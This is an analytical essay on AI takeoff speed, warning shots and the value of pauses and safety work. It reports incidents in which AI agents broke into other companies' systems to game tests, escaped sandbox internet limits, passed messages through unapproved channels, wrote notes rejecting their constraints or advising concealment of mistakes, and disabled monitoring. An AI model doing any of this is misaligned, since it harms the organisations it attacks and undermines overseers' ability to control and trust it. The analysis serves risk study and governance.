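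Even a self-sustaining acceleration might not last. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help with some parts of training more than others, which could produce growth spurts. If training has two equally expensive steps and AI makes one a hundred times cheaper, the total cost falls only by about half, and further gains on that step save almost nothing. AI might also get much better at improving algorithms, where a computer can check the results, while improving more slowly at messier work. That kind of acceleration could still be dangerous, because a computer can also check the results of programming and hacking.

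### One step below the threshold

Iterating on a chatbot that sometimes gives bad advice means releasing it, finding its faults and correcting them in the next version. It is much less clear what it means to iterate on a model that can almost do AI research without people. A LessWrong commenter raised this problem with Barak and asked whether anyone could risk looking for such a model's failures in the real world.

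OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has a rule for models beyond that point. If a model reaches the "Critical" level for self-improvement, OpenAI will halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards. A model reaches this level if it is a superhuman research scientist, or if it can sustain, for several months, a pace at which each new generation of models takes a fifth of the time that equivalent progress took in 2024. In the framework's example, a generation takes four weeks, so confirming that pace for three months would allow about three more generations before the company had to stop.

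Even without delay, the speed test can also be met too early or too late. A company might reach five times its 2024 pace with k still at 0.8, or cross the threshold at a much slower pace. The other test, for a superhuman research scientist, could give an earlier warning, but only if OpenAI recognised that it had one. A model just below "Critical" falls under the "High" level, for which the framework's only specific self-improvement safeguard is stronger security.

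To copy Fermi's team, a company would keep the model's ability fixed and measure the feedback. It could randomly assign research teams different amounts of AI help and compare their progress. Cunningham and colleagues suggest similar experiments, but warn that some would be expensive. If the estimate were 0.9 but could easily be wrong by 0.2, the company still couldn't tell which side of the threshold it was on.

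A company could also lower the feedback without making the model weaker. In Burtsev's terms, human review reduces χ, the fraction of AI-made improvements that reach the next system. Requiring people to approve every change, or limiting how much computing power AI may use for research, would work somewhat like the control rods in a nuclear reactor. But the same reviews slow down ordinary work, so companies have a strong reason to remove them. A management decision to do so could take a company across the threshold without any change to its model.

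Leaving the controls in place is not enough if the company keeps making the model more capable. The unused ability would build up, and dropping the reviews later could release it all at once, much as in the sudden takeoff Christiano described. Fermi's team eventually stopped adding uranium rather than keep adding it and rely on the rods to hold back the reaction. An AI company would likewise have to stop increasing the model's ability while it measured the feedback and decided whether people could control the next step.

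## Whether warnings appear and are acted on

Fermi's team could measure how close their pile was to the threshold. AI companies have no measurement as good. Many people therefore hope for a warning shot, a limited, survivable failure that reveals a larger danger. A warning shot helps only if it comes before the catastrophe, somebody notices it, people understand what it means, and they change what they are doing before a more dangerous system arrives.

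People often disagree about whether a failure, such as a chatbot threatening its users, shows how a stronger system might behave or is a minor bug that the company will soon patch. Serious damage can't settle the disagreement, because people would call a seriously damaging event a disaster rather than a warning. Someone who promises to worry about AI after a warning shot may therefore be committing to little, since they might count an event as a warning only if it already worries them. The promise means more if they say beforehand which events would count.

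### Whether to expect a warning

If a misaligned AI behaves well until it can win, as in Bostrom's treacherous turn, there will be no warning, and people have to do all the safety work in advance. Some people now think an AI is less likely to wait like this, because companies retrain or replace their models every few months. A model whose successor will have different goals loses its chance by waiting, so it might make a clumsy attempt while it still can. Models' abilities are also very uneven, and one that is excellent at breaking into computers may be bad at judging whether it will get caught. People who make this argument acknowledge that a model able to shape its successor's goals could wait without losing its chance.

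In *Will there be warning shots?*, another part of the online supplement to their book, Yudkowsky and Soares (2025) answer "Maybe". They think a superintelligence would give no warning, because an AI that could defeat humanity wouldn't make a mistake that left people time to switch it off. They also don't expect damage to grow in proportion to ability, so they don't think an AI a tenth of the way to superintelligence would destroy a tenth of the planet.

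A warning would then have to come from a much weaker AI, and people could easily draw the wrong lesson from it. Suppose a terrorist tricks a chatbot into helping make a biological weapon. AI companies could respond that they must hurry to build an AI that defends against pandemics, or that a smarter chatbot would have recognized the trick.

People may not learn that an AI was responsible for the harm it caused. For example, an AI that runs intensive-care equipment in many hospitals might let patients die because it calculates that this reduces costs and suffering. One hospital might blame a power cut and another a faulty update, while a victim's family suspects murder. By the time investigators found the real cause, most of the public could have settled on another explanation or lost interest.

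Yudkowsky and Soares use COVID-19 as an example of a warning that changed little. Scientists still disagree about whether the pandemic began with a laboratory accident. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that even a remote possibility of one should have been enough reason to ban research that makes viruses more dangerous, yet in August 2025 they found it continuing "largely unfettered". They contrast this with the attacks of 11 September 2001, after which the United States overthrew the largely unrelated government of Iraq because some officials had already wanted to. A shock can cause drastic action, but the action may be one that powerful people already wanted.

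Both sides therefore recommend preparing now. People who expect warnings want companies and governments to decide how they would respond before panic or commercial interest affects the decision, while Yudkowsky and Soares want the world to halt frontier AI development without waiting for a warning. Preparation can also do harm, because campaigners who expect a warning to help their cause have a reason to exaggerate ambiguous evidence, and each false alarm makes the next one less credible.

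### How a failure becomes normal

People can stop heeding a warning when it keeps recurring. The space shuttle Challenger broke apart soon after launch in January 1986, killing its crew of seven, because a rubber seal in one of its booster rockets failed. Hot gas had damaged such seals on earlier flights, contrary to the design, but those shuttles returned safely. According to the sociologist Diane Vaughan, engineers and managers gradually came to treat the damage as an acceptable risk, a process she called the normalization of deviance. In her account, nobody had to break the rules or knowingly gamble with lives, because each decision seemed reasonable in light of the previous ones.

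The safe flights were weaker evidence than they seemed. Suppose engineers first think it equally likely that damaged seals destroy one flight in ten or one in a thousand. After seven such flights without a disaster, the probability that the higher figure is right becomes

$$\frac{0.9^7}{0.9^7 + 0.999^7} \approx 0.325$$

The risk has fallen only from a half to about a third, which is still far too high for another launch. A run of harmless AI incidents is even less reassuring, because the next model will be more capable than the ones that did no damage.

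Yudkowsky and Soares expect something similar with AI. They say people have already responded with "a collective shrug" to laboratory evidence of models lying, attempting blackmail and trying to escape, partly because each case looked contrived or harmless. They think people will therefore see a slightly more competent attempt as old news.

In aviation, by contrast, American authorities investigate every crash exhaustively, and Yudkowsky and Soares credit their detailed knowledge with keeping fatal accidents below one per twenty million flight hours. Some people think AI safety should work this way too. They think the main value of an accident is that it gives engineers a real failure to study, with details nobody would have imagined in a laboratory, rather than that it frightens politicians.

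But investigators can learn this much only if they already understand the machine fairly well. After a fire killed the three Apollo 1 astronauts in 1967, NASA traced the probable cause to a worn wire near a leaking coolant line, in a cabin full of pure oxygen. Its later Apollo spacecraft worked on fifteen of sixteen missions. Yudkowsky and Soares say AI companies can't trace bad behaviour to a specific fault like that wire, so they retrain the model until the behaviour becomes rare. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out*, Fazl Barez, who leads an AI governance programme at Oxford, warns that such retraining may leave the cause in place.

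This objection is strong when investigators ask why a model misbehaved, but weaker for everything around the model, such as test barriers, alarms and staff decisions. These are ordinary engineering and management, which investigators can examine much as they would at an airline.

### The attack on Hugging Face

OpenAI had several warnings before its agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026. *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security* (Frenkel, Volz and Freedman, New York Times, 29 September) reported that two employees had emailed top executives months earlier, worried that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. Executives answered that the tests had to go as fast as possible to release the models on time, and the employees said no new security measures followed. In the version published by DT Next, an OpenAI spokesperson says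 the company takes all such concerns seriously but recognises that it needs to improve its security faster.

The executives' reply looks more like deadline pressure than normalization of deviance, because they cited the schedule, not a record of harmless incidents. Another case may fit Vaughan's description better. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI itself found it had missed, and failed to act on, several signs that models were exploiting security flaws and leaving their test environments.

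The last warning came days before the attack. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026) reports that an internal service the agents were misusing broke down on 4 July, and that OpenAI began treating this as a security incident the next day. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face* reports that Hugging Face later reconstructed about 17,600 actions by the attackers between 9 and 13 July. About two and a half days of that activity took place inside Hugging Face's own systems. OpenAI had therefore been responding to a security incident for four days when those actions began, apparently without realising what the agents could do next.

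Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July, and OpenAI said on 21 July that its agents were responsible. Most of the activity came from a research model that OpenAI did not plan to release. The damage was small. Hugging Face said the only customer content the agents reached was five datasets that seemed to be related to tests of hacking skill.

On 26 August OpenAI, whose agents had caused the incident, called it a "warning shot" for itself and for the world, and said that many other companies' models, including open-source ones, would soon have comparable abilities. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) describes OpenAI's 37-page report and a separate 91-page analysis by METR and Redwood Research. But OpenAI had asked those two organisations to look only at 7 to 13 July. That period excludes what an accident investigator would most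 want to understand, namely the employees' emails, the signals that OpenAI missed and the first two days of its security response.

Investigators also disagree about what the agents were looking for. METR concluded that they were mainly trying to find out how OpenAI scored the test, while Hugging Face's investigators believed they were looking for the answers. In either case, the agents were pursuing a better test result, not a hidden plan to take power. The attack is therefore strong evidence that capable agents will cross boundaries to reach an ordinary goal, but much weaker evidence about whether models are scheming.

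### How the other incidents came to light

Other companies soon disclosed similar failures. The table draws mainly on a list in KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*, and the German wiki case comes from Forlini (2026), *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue*.

| Company | What its agents did | When the public learned | How it came out |
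|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Broke into Hugging Face in July | 16 July | The victim detected the intrusion |
| Anthropic | Broke into three organisations | 30 July | Staff reviewed 141,000 test runs |
| Meta | Broke into another company | 5 August | Meta blamed a faulty setup during testing by an outside firm |
| OpenAI | Used a page on a German wiki to exchange messages | Early September | Outsiders reported it before OpenAI did |
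| Google | Broke into three companies in May | 18 September | Google disclosed it after the Wall Street Journal asked |

Anthropic's review is the most encouraging of these because its staff searched old records for failures. The Google case shows how a warning can be wasted. Google's agents broke into other companies two months before OpenAI's did. If Google had found and published this in May, OpenAI would have had a concrete reason to check its own tests before July.

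Noticing an attack does not always reveal who is responsible. On 28 September, the AI evaluation group Transluce described attempts by AI agents to hack a Canadian government website. The tactics resembled those of OpenAI's agents, but Transluce would not confidently attribute the attempts to OpenAI.

### The training pauses and another escape

OpenAI announced its first pause on 18 August, in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*. For two weeks it had stopped reinforcement learning, the training that rewards good results, on its latest models intended for release. It also kept its largest planned training run on hold while it checked its safeguards with smaller runs. A significant number of other jobs stayed paused until OpenAI could move them to more secure systems.

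OpenAI gave two reasons for the pause. One was the attack, and the other was early evidence that its next model, Astra, might reach the highest level of hacking ability in the company's safety framework. OpenAI might have paused for the second reason alone, so the pause doesn't prove that the company acted on the warning from the attack.

On 17 September the company published reports of six more incidents and a framework for reporting such cases. On 27 occasions during training, an unreleased version of Astra left notes for its own later use that rejected its normal constraints and any "obligation to be subservient". GPT-5.6 Sol wrote notes that included advice to conceal mistakes. In two other incidents, agents passed messages or files to each other through unapproved channels.

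An agent escaped again three days later, on 20 September, when it got past the limits on its internet access during a training run and questioned an outside chatbot. According to 日本時事新聞, OpenAI's monitoring flagged this within 15 minutes and a person began checking three minutes later, but the company took about two and a half hours to stop the run. California's attorney general, who later sued OpenAI, stresses that nothing stopped the run automatically. After the incident, OpenAI halted training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October and added two independent barriers.

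OpenAI had partly learned from its earlier failure. In July the victim had announced the attack before OpenAI did, whereas in September OpenAI's own alarm went off within minutes. But an agent still got out even though the company had already tightened its safeguards, and the slowest part of the response was deciding to stop it.

On 28 September, around the time it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, OpenAI proposed a stricter rule in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*. Developers would have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally this would be a safety case, an organised argument from evidence like those used in other dangerous industries. OpenAI calls this an aspiration and admits that matching the rigour of aviation or nuclear power is hard because new behaviour emerges at each level of capability.

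In early October, OpenAI reported that agents its own staff were using had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). A month later, the company published research which found that models become harder to supervise as they become more capable. These findings may matter more than another break-in would have, because so many of the new safeguards rely on monitoring.

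### The requirements of 18 November

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, divides a model's life into research, use by staff and public release. Before a model moves to the next stage, it and its safeguards have to pass a safety review. OpenAI now trains frontier models without an internet connection. It monitors all research use of these models, and the work stops automatically if monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet. Staff can also order a stop, which takes effect within 35 seconds.

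The 35 seconds begin only when somebody gives the order. On 20 September the order took over two hours to come, so the automatic stop is the more useful change. But it deals with a kind of failure OpenAI has already seen, and it depends on an alarm that the model can't switch off.

OpenAI says it cannot yet rely on alignment alone to prevent harm during research, so it relies mainly on isolation and monitoring. When staff start using a model in their daily work, the model gets access to the internet, internal messages and the company's source code. Isolation then protects less, and safety depends more on alignment. OpenAI describes this step as a major change in risk and requires alignment tests before it, so the hardest judgment comes before any customer has used the model.

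These changes are substantial, and IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* reports that OpenAI expects some of its safety measures to slow its releases. However, OpenAI did not publish the changes until 120 days after it admitted responsibility for the attack, and by then it had begun to release GPT-6 Astra. The delay was shorter for the many changes it made before November, but a warning has to change practice before the next model arrives.

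### What outsiders can check and compel

Outside review has grown since July. In November OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and the AI research company Goodfire, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Apollo will examine whether models could secretly work against their developers and whether OpenAI would notice. METR will assess alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. OpenAI says the work also supports its commitments under the voluntary accord it and other companies signed at the White House in September.

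The reviewers get less access than OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised. Head Topics' *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* reports that he spoke of "employee level" access. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, says that only two of the four organisations seem free to talk to employees and that none can read internal messages. OpenAI replies that no standards exist yet for such reviews, that reviewers can ask to speak to more people, and that it expects to deepen the arrangements. The limits matter because employees emailed one of the earliest warnings before July, and a reviewer with access only to the models would probably have missed it.

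Disclosure also remains incomplete. OpenAI's reporting framework is voluntary. When California sued the company on 16 November, the state said OpenAI had made 27 loss-of-control incidents public but had told investigators of more than 80. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* notes that the company reported these cases itself and that they are not 80 confirmed attacks. Smalley (2026), in *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*, quotes the state's allegation that OpenAI refused to give detailed information about all the incidents it knew of.

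Investigators would need to see a private list of small failures to tell whether a problem is spreading or becoming normal. There may be good reasons to withhold some details, such as the risk of teaching people how to attack computers. If the allegation is true, though, that wouldn't explain keeping them from a regulator. OpenAI says in CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* that it has made an "extensive and transparent effort" to deal with misaligned behaviour and that the suit singles it out for a problem every major AI lab has identified.

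No court has ruled on the lawsuit, which rests on existing unfair competition and public nuisance law. California wants a court to order changes in OpenAI's practices and make it give up any profits from the alleged misconduct. It also seeks penalties of up to $2,500 per violation from each of two defendants. If the court counted 80 incidents as one violation each, the penalties would total at most $400,000, though it could count violations very differently. An order to change how OpenAI trains and tests its models would matter much more.

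By late 2026 the warning had changed company practice a good deal, outside review somewhat and enforceable law hardly at all. OpenAI has since proposed shared limits on how far AI may exceed human ability, but InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) notes that the company left open how anyone would enforce them. Anthropic announced in November that it would delay training its next model by at least six weeks. According to InfoCom, the company said it made this decision independently of any incidents, although the delay looks like another response to the warning.

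### Harm that never produces a failure

All these incidents had a date and somebody to hold responsible, but some serious harms might have neither. In 2025 Kulveit and colleagues used the term "gradual disempowerment" for the danger that people slowly lose influence over their societies without any AI rebelling. Governments and companies serve people partly because they need workers, customers, taxpayers and soldiers. If AI supplies most of what people now provide, these institutions could keep working, and even grow richer, with less and less reason to do what people want.

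Each step in handing decisions to AI can be attractive to whoever takes it. A firm that insists on human managers may lose business to one that doesn't, and a minister may get better advice from a model than from a department. If people hand over 5% of their remaining decisions to AI every year, they will make fewer than half of their original decisions after 14 years and about a tenth after 45, though no single year will look like an emergency. Better alignment would not necessarily help, since every model might be doing just what its owner asked.

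People can keep influence without being economically useful. Retired people, for example, are powerful voters in many countries. But they vote in states that still depend on other people to collect taxes, staff the courts and obey orders. Nobody knows whether their right to vote would last if the state needed almost no one.

Kasirzadeh's idea of accumulative risk also involves slow damage, but it can end in a sudden collapse. Many moderate harms, such as fraud, disinformation and cyberattacks, weaken a society until it cannot absorb a shock it would once have survived. The harms can be worse in combination. For example, a bank recovers more easily from a cyberattack if its customers believe what it tells them, but disinformation may already have destroyed that trust. Afterwards, investigators could blame the final attack and overlook the years of damage that made it fatal. There would be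 warnings, but each might go to a different authority, and none would look serious enough alone.

A common reply is that slow harm gives people many opportunities to intervene, such as elections, court cases, and decisions by companies or ministries about whether to adopt a new system. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, gives a general reason for this view. He argues that building AI is not like rolling dice with a fixed chance of disaster, because the risk depends heavily on what developers and societies choose to do. If people made ten independent attempts to stop a harm, each with a 20% chance of success, the probability that at least one would succeed is about 89%.

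The chances of success at each point are probably not independent. Suppose that in half of possible futures people are willing and able to act, and have a 40% chance of succeeding at each point, while in the other half they never act. The average chance at each point is still 20%, but the probability that they ever succeed is only about 50%. In the futures where nobody acts, slower development would make no difference, even if it added a hundred more points.

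The reply, which Swoboda and colleagues criticised in 2025, also depends on people recognising when to intervene, agreeing on what to do and still having the power to do it. Gradual disempowerment would reduce that power as the evidence became clearer. A country that can easily limit its use of AI today may find such limits ruinous once its hospitals, tax offices and army depend on AI.

OpenAI's two training halts in 2026 show that a company will sometimes use such a point. But OpenAI halted training after specific incidents that it could date and investigate. For a slow harm, people would have to choose a measure beforehand, such as the share of important decisions that a person still reviews, and agree on the level at which they would act.

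## What step size, pace and timing do to the value of safety work

People can have many opportunities to act against a danger and still achieve little, because they start too late or don't know what to do. The case for more safety work depends on how large the risk is, how much the work reduces it, whether others would do it anyway, and whether it is better to do it now or later. Gradual development can strengthen or weaken the case through each of these factors.

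| Factor | How gradual development can strengthen the case | How it can weaken the case |
|---|---|---|
| Size of the risk | The world spends longer with dangerous systems before anyone can make them safe | Builders fix many faults along the way, so less risk remains |
| How much work reduces it | Researchers can try their ideas on real systems | A fix for this year's system may be useless on next year's |
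| Whether others would do it anyway | Companies concentrate on faults that customers notice and neglect the rest | Visible faults attract companies, regulators and academics |
| Now or later | Long research projects have time to finish and can protect many later systems | Researchers lose less by waiting for better systems to study |

Suppose the risk of catastrophe is 30%, a research programme would remove a tenth of it, and others would have done half of that work anyway. The programme then lowers the risk by 1.5 percentage points. If development became more gradual, the risk might fall to 20%, while the share the programme could remove might double to a fifth. The programme would then lower the risk by 2 points if others would still have done half the work, but by only 1 point if they would have done three quarters. So a person can believe both that gradual development makes AI safer and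 that it strengthens the case for safety work.

The answer also depends on the kind of safety work. A company has a commercial reason to fix a chatbot that insults its users. It has much less reason to study a tendency that no current product shows, such as hiding a goal until the system can achieve it. Extra work on such tendencies stays valuable even if gradual development leads companies to fix visible problems like insults.

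### Danger for each advance and for each month

Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, models how pace affects risk. Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, takes from Bostrom the distinction between step hazard, the danger of advancing to a new capability level, and state hazard, the danger of each month spent at a level. The total hazard at any moment is

$$\lambda = \left[h(F) + k(F)\,\frac{dF}{dt}\right]e^{-S}$$

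λ is roughly the chance per month that people irreversibly lose control of AI, if they have not already lost it. F is the capability of the developer's best model, on a scale from 0 to 1. The state hazard h(F) applies to each month spent at capability F, and the step hazard k(F) applies to each unit of capability gained. S is the stock of safety knowledge, and each extra 0.693 halves both hazards.

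Adding up λ over the whole period gives a total H, and the probability of catastrophe is 1 − e⁻ᴴ. If nobody learns anything, S stays at zero and the total is

$$H = \int_0^1 h(F)\,\frac{dt}{dF}\,dF + \int_0^1 k(F)\,dF$$

The term dt/dF is the time spent per unit of capability, so slower development makes the first integral larger. The second integral doesn't involve time. A developer that slows down without learning anything therefore faces more state hazard and the same step hazard.

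Dividing the advance into more steps doesn't by itself make it safer. If a step of size x carries a hazard of kx, n steps of size 1/n carry a total hazard of n × k/n = k, the same as a single step of size 1. Small steps can make the advance safer only if people learn between them, or if large steps are disproportionately dangerous, for example because several safeguards fail together.

### An example with ten steps

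The numbers in this table are illustrative. Nobody has measured them for real AI systems.

| Path to the same capability | Total hazard | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| One leap | 0.693 | 50% |
| Ten equal steps, no learning | 0.693 | 50% |
| Ten steps, with learning that makes each 10% less dangerous than the last | 0.451 | 36% |
| The same, plus a state hazard of 0.02 for each step | 0.651 | 48% |
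| The same, but learning makes each step only 5% less dangerous than the last | 0.756 | 53% |
| Ten steps, no learning or state hazard, but danger rises with the square of step size | 0.069 | 7% |

Learning lowers the chance of catastrophe from 50% to 36%, but the risk from time spent with dangerous systems (the state hazard) raises it to 48%. With the state hazard included, learning has to cut the risk of each later step by about 8% for the ten steps to be as safe as the leap. If only half of each lesson transfers, the ten steps are more dangerous than the leap. The example assumes that learning doesn't reduce the state hazard. In Gan's model, safety knowledge lowers both hazards, and if it did so here, the chance of catastrophe would be 44% instead of 48%.

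The number of steps matters less than how much people learn while taking them. If builders took twenty steps of half the size over the same period and learned as much in total, the chance would still be about 36% before adding any state hazard.

Safety work is valuable here because it speeds up learning. If it doubled the reduction in risk from 10% to 20% per step, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 48% to 40%. This benefit would not exist if AI arrived in one leap, because there would be no later steps in which to apply the lessons. People would have to do all the useful work beforehand.

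The last row of the table depends on a different assumption, about how danger grows with step size, and this assumption makes a much bigger difference than learning does. Researchers have no good way to test it because they cannot observe the large, catastrophic jumps that would settle the question.

### How much a month of delay is worth

Gan applies the model to a scenario from the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI. In this scenario, a developer goes from an AI that fully automates software engineering to one that outperforms top experts at virtually every cognitive task. At full speed, this takes 18 months and carries a 75% chance of catastrophe. The group also judged that capping each company's risk would lower the chance to about 40%. Gan treats the cap as a one-year pause and calculates that, for the pause to have that effect, one month of safety research at the usual effort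 would have to remove 8.3% of all later danger.

That figure is only as reliable as the judgments behind it. Gan notes that surveys of AI researchers report median risks of 5% to 10%, far below the 75% that the scenario assumes.

For a pause after which the developer resumes its old path, the hazard saved by a short extra delay is, per month,

$$v = mA - w$$

where m is the safety knowledge gained in a month, A is all the hazard still ahead, and w is the hazard of waiting with the current model. At the start of the scenario, m is 0.086, A is 1.386 and w is only 0.002, so a month of delay saves about 0.117. By month 16 the value is negative. The current model is already dangerous to keep running, and little of the advance remains for new knowledge to protect. If research produces nothing, m is zero and a month of delay only adds danger.

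To include transfer, Gan assumes that safety knowledge fades as capability grows. After a gain of ΔF in capability, a fraction

$$R = e^{-d\,\Delta F}$$

of the earlier knowledge is still useful. With d = 0 all of it survives, and with d = 0.693 half survives from the beginning of the scenario to the end. Gan then compares twelve-month pauses in which the developer moves its capability researchers' computing power to safety.

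| Knowledge that survives | Productivity of safety research by the end | Best month to start the pause | Chance of catastrophe, down from 75% |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | Unchanged | 0 | 15% |
| Half | Unchanged | 2.1 | 31% |
| Half | Tripled | 9.2 | 27% |

Poor transfer roughly doubles the remaining risk, from 15% to 31%, but on its own hardly changes when the pause should start. Waiting for better models becomes worthwhile only if transfer is poor and the better models also make research much more productive. Even then, waiting until month 9 instead of pausing at once gains only about three percentage points.

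### Whether holding back stores up a jump

A common objection to slowing down is that chips and ideas keep accumulating, so development jumps forward once the slowdown ends. In Gan's scenario, a developer's computing power doubles every six months whether or not the developer does capability research. If it pauses that research for twelve months at the start and then resumes with its usual share of computing power, it finishes only 5.2 months late.

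This catching up can lower the risk even if safety research achieves nothing. The early pause adds 0.028 of hazard while the developer waits with a fairly harmless model, but catching up then removes 0.201 because the developer spends less time at each of the more dangerous levels. The chance of catastrophe falls by nearly five percentage points. A pause that starts after about month 13 raises it, because the developer then waits with a much more dangerous model.

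But this result assumes that step hazard is proportional to speed. If fast progress is disproportionately dangerous, catching up could do more harm than the pause prevented. Anyone who favours small steps because large jumps are especially risky therefore also has reason to fear a pause that ends in a rush.

A developer can avoid the rush by resuming at its original pace. After a year's pause its computing power has quadrupled, so it can keep that pace with 12.5% of that computing power instead of 50%, and use the rest for safety research or customers. But somebody would have to hold it to that pace when it could go much faster, so a plan for a pause needs rules for what happens afterwards.

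Withholding a release creates a different sort of jump, in which the public gets several improvements at once. This does little harm if the main danger is a model escaping its developer, because the public can't do much about that, but more if hospitals, banks and police need time to prepare for what the model's users will do.

### Releases and racing

Gradual development leaves time for rivals to respond to each other, which a single leap by one company would not. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, models companies that compete for commercial leadership but would all lose everything in a catastrophe. A company that speeds up gets the full benefit of arriving earlier, but counts only its own share of the danger it adds. Each of N racing companies accepts another month of delay only if the delay lowers total hazard by at least

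$$Nr + \kappa(N-1)\pi$$

Here r is the monthly discount rate, π is the share of the industry's value that goes to the winner, and κ measures how much a month's head start improves the odds of winning. A common rule binding every company would need a saving of only r, because no company would gain or lose ground. With three companies and Gan's inputs, the saving needed is 8.3% a month for racing companies but only 0.25% under the common rule. The rule would lengthen development from the race's 18 months to 69 and lower the risk from 75% to 6%.

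Gan chose the value of κ so that racing companies would put half their computing power into capability research, so the model can't show how strong the real race is. It does show that a larger κ would make the race stronger. If κ were twice as large, the companies would finish in under 15 months with an 81% risk, and if it were half as large, they would take 29 months with a 49% risk.

This helps with the dispute over frequent releases, although Gan does not model releases. People who think releases fuel a race point out that each one shows rivals what is possible and pressures them to respond. In Gan's model, this matters if releases make a head start more valuable, for example because early customers tend to stay. Frequent releases could also make a head start less valuable, if customers switch easily and a better product is never more than a few weeks away. Nobody has established which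 effect is larger, and the answer probably differs between a chatbot that people can replace in a minute and an agent that a company has built into all its software.

Publishing research has a clearer effect in the model. If every company published its capability findings immediately, none could get ahead, and all would slow to the pace set by the common rule. Real companies publish late and keep much secret. Their findings also reach foreign rivals, which Gan leaves out of this model.

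### Amodei's call to slow down

According to Gan, Amodei thought the slowdown he called for in September 2026 could give researchers an extra year or two to work on alignment, interpretability (the study of what happens inside a model) and testing. He also thought safety researchers can get much more done with current models than with earlier ones.

If he is right about productivity, each month is worth more than it used to be, which is the strongest part of his case. But better research tools don't ensure that the results will transfer. Gan calculates that if safety research were less than 57% as productive as the scenario assumes, no plan could keep risk under the scenario's monthly limit of about 5% without delaying development by more than a year. Governments would then have to choose between more danger and a longer delay before knowing how productive the research was.

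The call also depends on other companies joining. If one of the three companies in Gan's racing model slowed almost to a stop, its rivals would cut their research share from 50% to 35%. The risk would fall from 75% to 57%, a drop only about a quarter as large as a common rule would achieve. The voluntary White House accord sets no limit on speed. Gan estimates that even if the accord's audits led every company to raise the share of its computing power devoted to safety from 5% to 25%, the risk would still be 54%, partly because the companies would respond by racing faster.

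Foreign competition makes the timing more important. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, supposes that a rival country is six months behind. The rival would need twelve months to catch a leader that stopped, because it advances mostly by learning from the leader and has less to learn as the gap closes. A one-year pause would lower the worldwide risk from 80% to 29% if only the leader paused, and to 27% if both countries did. A slowdown late in development can instead raise the worldwide risk. One form of risk limit lowers the risk from the leader's own AI from 75% to 65% but raises the worldwide risk to 97%, because the rival catches up when both countries' systems are most dangerous.

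These numbers rest on the assumption that the first country to finish ends the danger everywhere, perhaps by using its AI for defence. With a two-year pause by both countries, the worldwide risk is 7% under that assumption, but 79% if each country's AI stays dangerous until that country finishes. Anyone who finds the optimistic assumption implausible should therefore expect much less from a pause, unless the pause also improves the rival's safety research.

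An agreement to pause also becomes harder to keep. Computing power keeps growing, so a country that cheats later catches up faster. In Gan's example the time left to respond falls from 12 months at the start of the pause to 5.7 months after two years, although neither country's AI has visibly changed. To deter cheating, inspectors must be able to detect it at a monthly rate of at least

$$\frac{\xi}{w}$$

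where w is the time left to respond and ξ measures how tempting it is to cheat. As w shrinks, the necessary inspections become more expensive, and after about 19 months they cost more than the countries gain from cooperating. Halving the cost of inspection extends the agreement to about 32 months. If both countries also commit to equally good safety research, and can verify it, the limit at the original cost moves from 19 to about 25 months. Research on how to verify such agreements is itself safety work, and it has to be ready before the pause begins.

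### Whether to work now or wait

The philosopher Toby Ord's argument in *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (2014) favours early work on priorities, skills and the field's growth, and later work on the details of particular dangers. The further away a danger is, the less people know about what will help, which favours leaving detailed work on it until later. But it is easier to set a field's direction before many people have committed to another one. Training and recruiting researchers early also brings benefits for longer. And some research has to be done in sequence, so adding people at the last moment cannot make up for a late start.

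In 2019, Hanson argued for waiting because people would know more later. That argument favours testing and repairing actual systems over designing safeguards for imagined ones, and it counts more against the safety work of 2012 than against work today. Researchers can now examine agents that have broken into real companies, so anyone who accepted Hanson's reasoning in 2019 has good grounds to support far more safety work in 2026, unless they believe that truly dangerous AI will work in a completely different way.

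That possibility also worries some people who take the danger very seriously. In an older online discussion, one participant argued that safety methods depend on the basic design of how a system learns and computes, so researchers can't develop them far in advance. Each new design would force careful developers to stop and work out new methods, while careless ones used it immediately and took over more of the economy. Another participant, who was more hopeful, tentatively favoured anything that brought serious safety work forward by twice as much as it brought AI forward, and called a ratio of ten to one a clear win.

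They disagreed about whether careful developers could ever catch up. If a design changes every few years and each change makes old methods useless, even a large head start may not help for long. This favours work that applies to many designs, such as computer security, independent testing, incident reporting and laws that hold careless developers back.

Steven Byrnes, who studies the safety of brain-like AI, thinks some technical safety work can and must start early. He was replying to Dileep George, an AI and neuroscience researcher who had suggested that people would notice problems and adapt as AI gradually developed. Both expected the most capable future AI to learn somewhat like the human cortex, the brain's outer layer, and not to be a large language model.

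Byrnes points out that most of the gradual progress on such a method would get little attention, because the early versions would perform worse than existing products. People would notice only once it worked very well, and by then there might be a couple of years left, or possibly none. The chips, software and engineers that now serve language models could quickly move to the new method, and Byrnes guesses that training a system to the level of a competent adult would take months. He adds that progress could be too fast for people to react to even if it isn't instantaneous.

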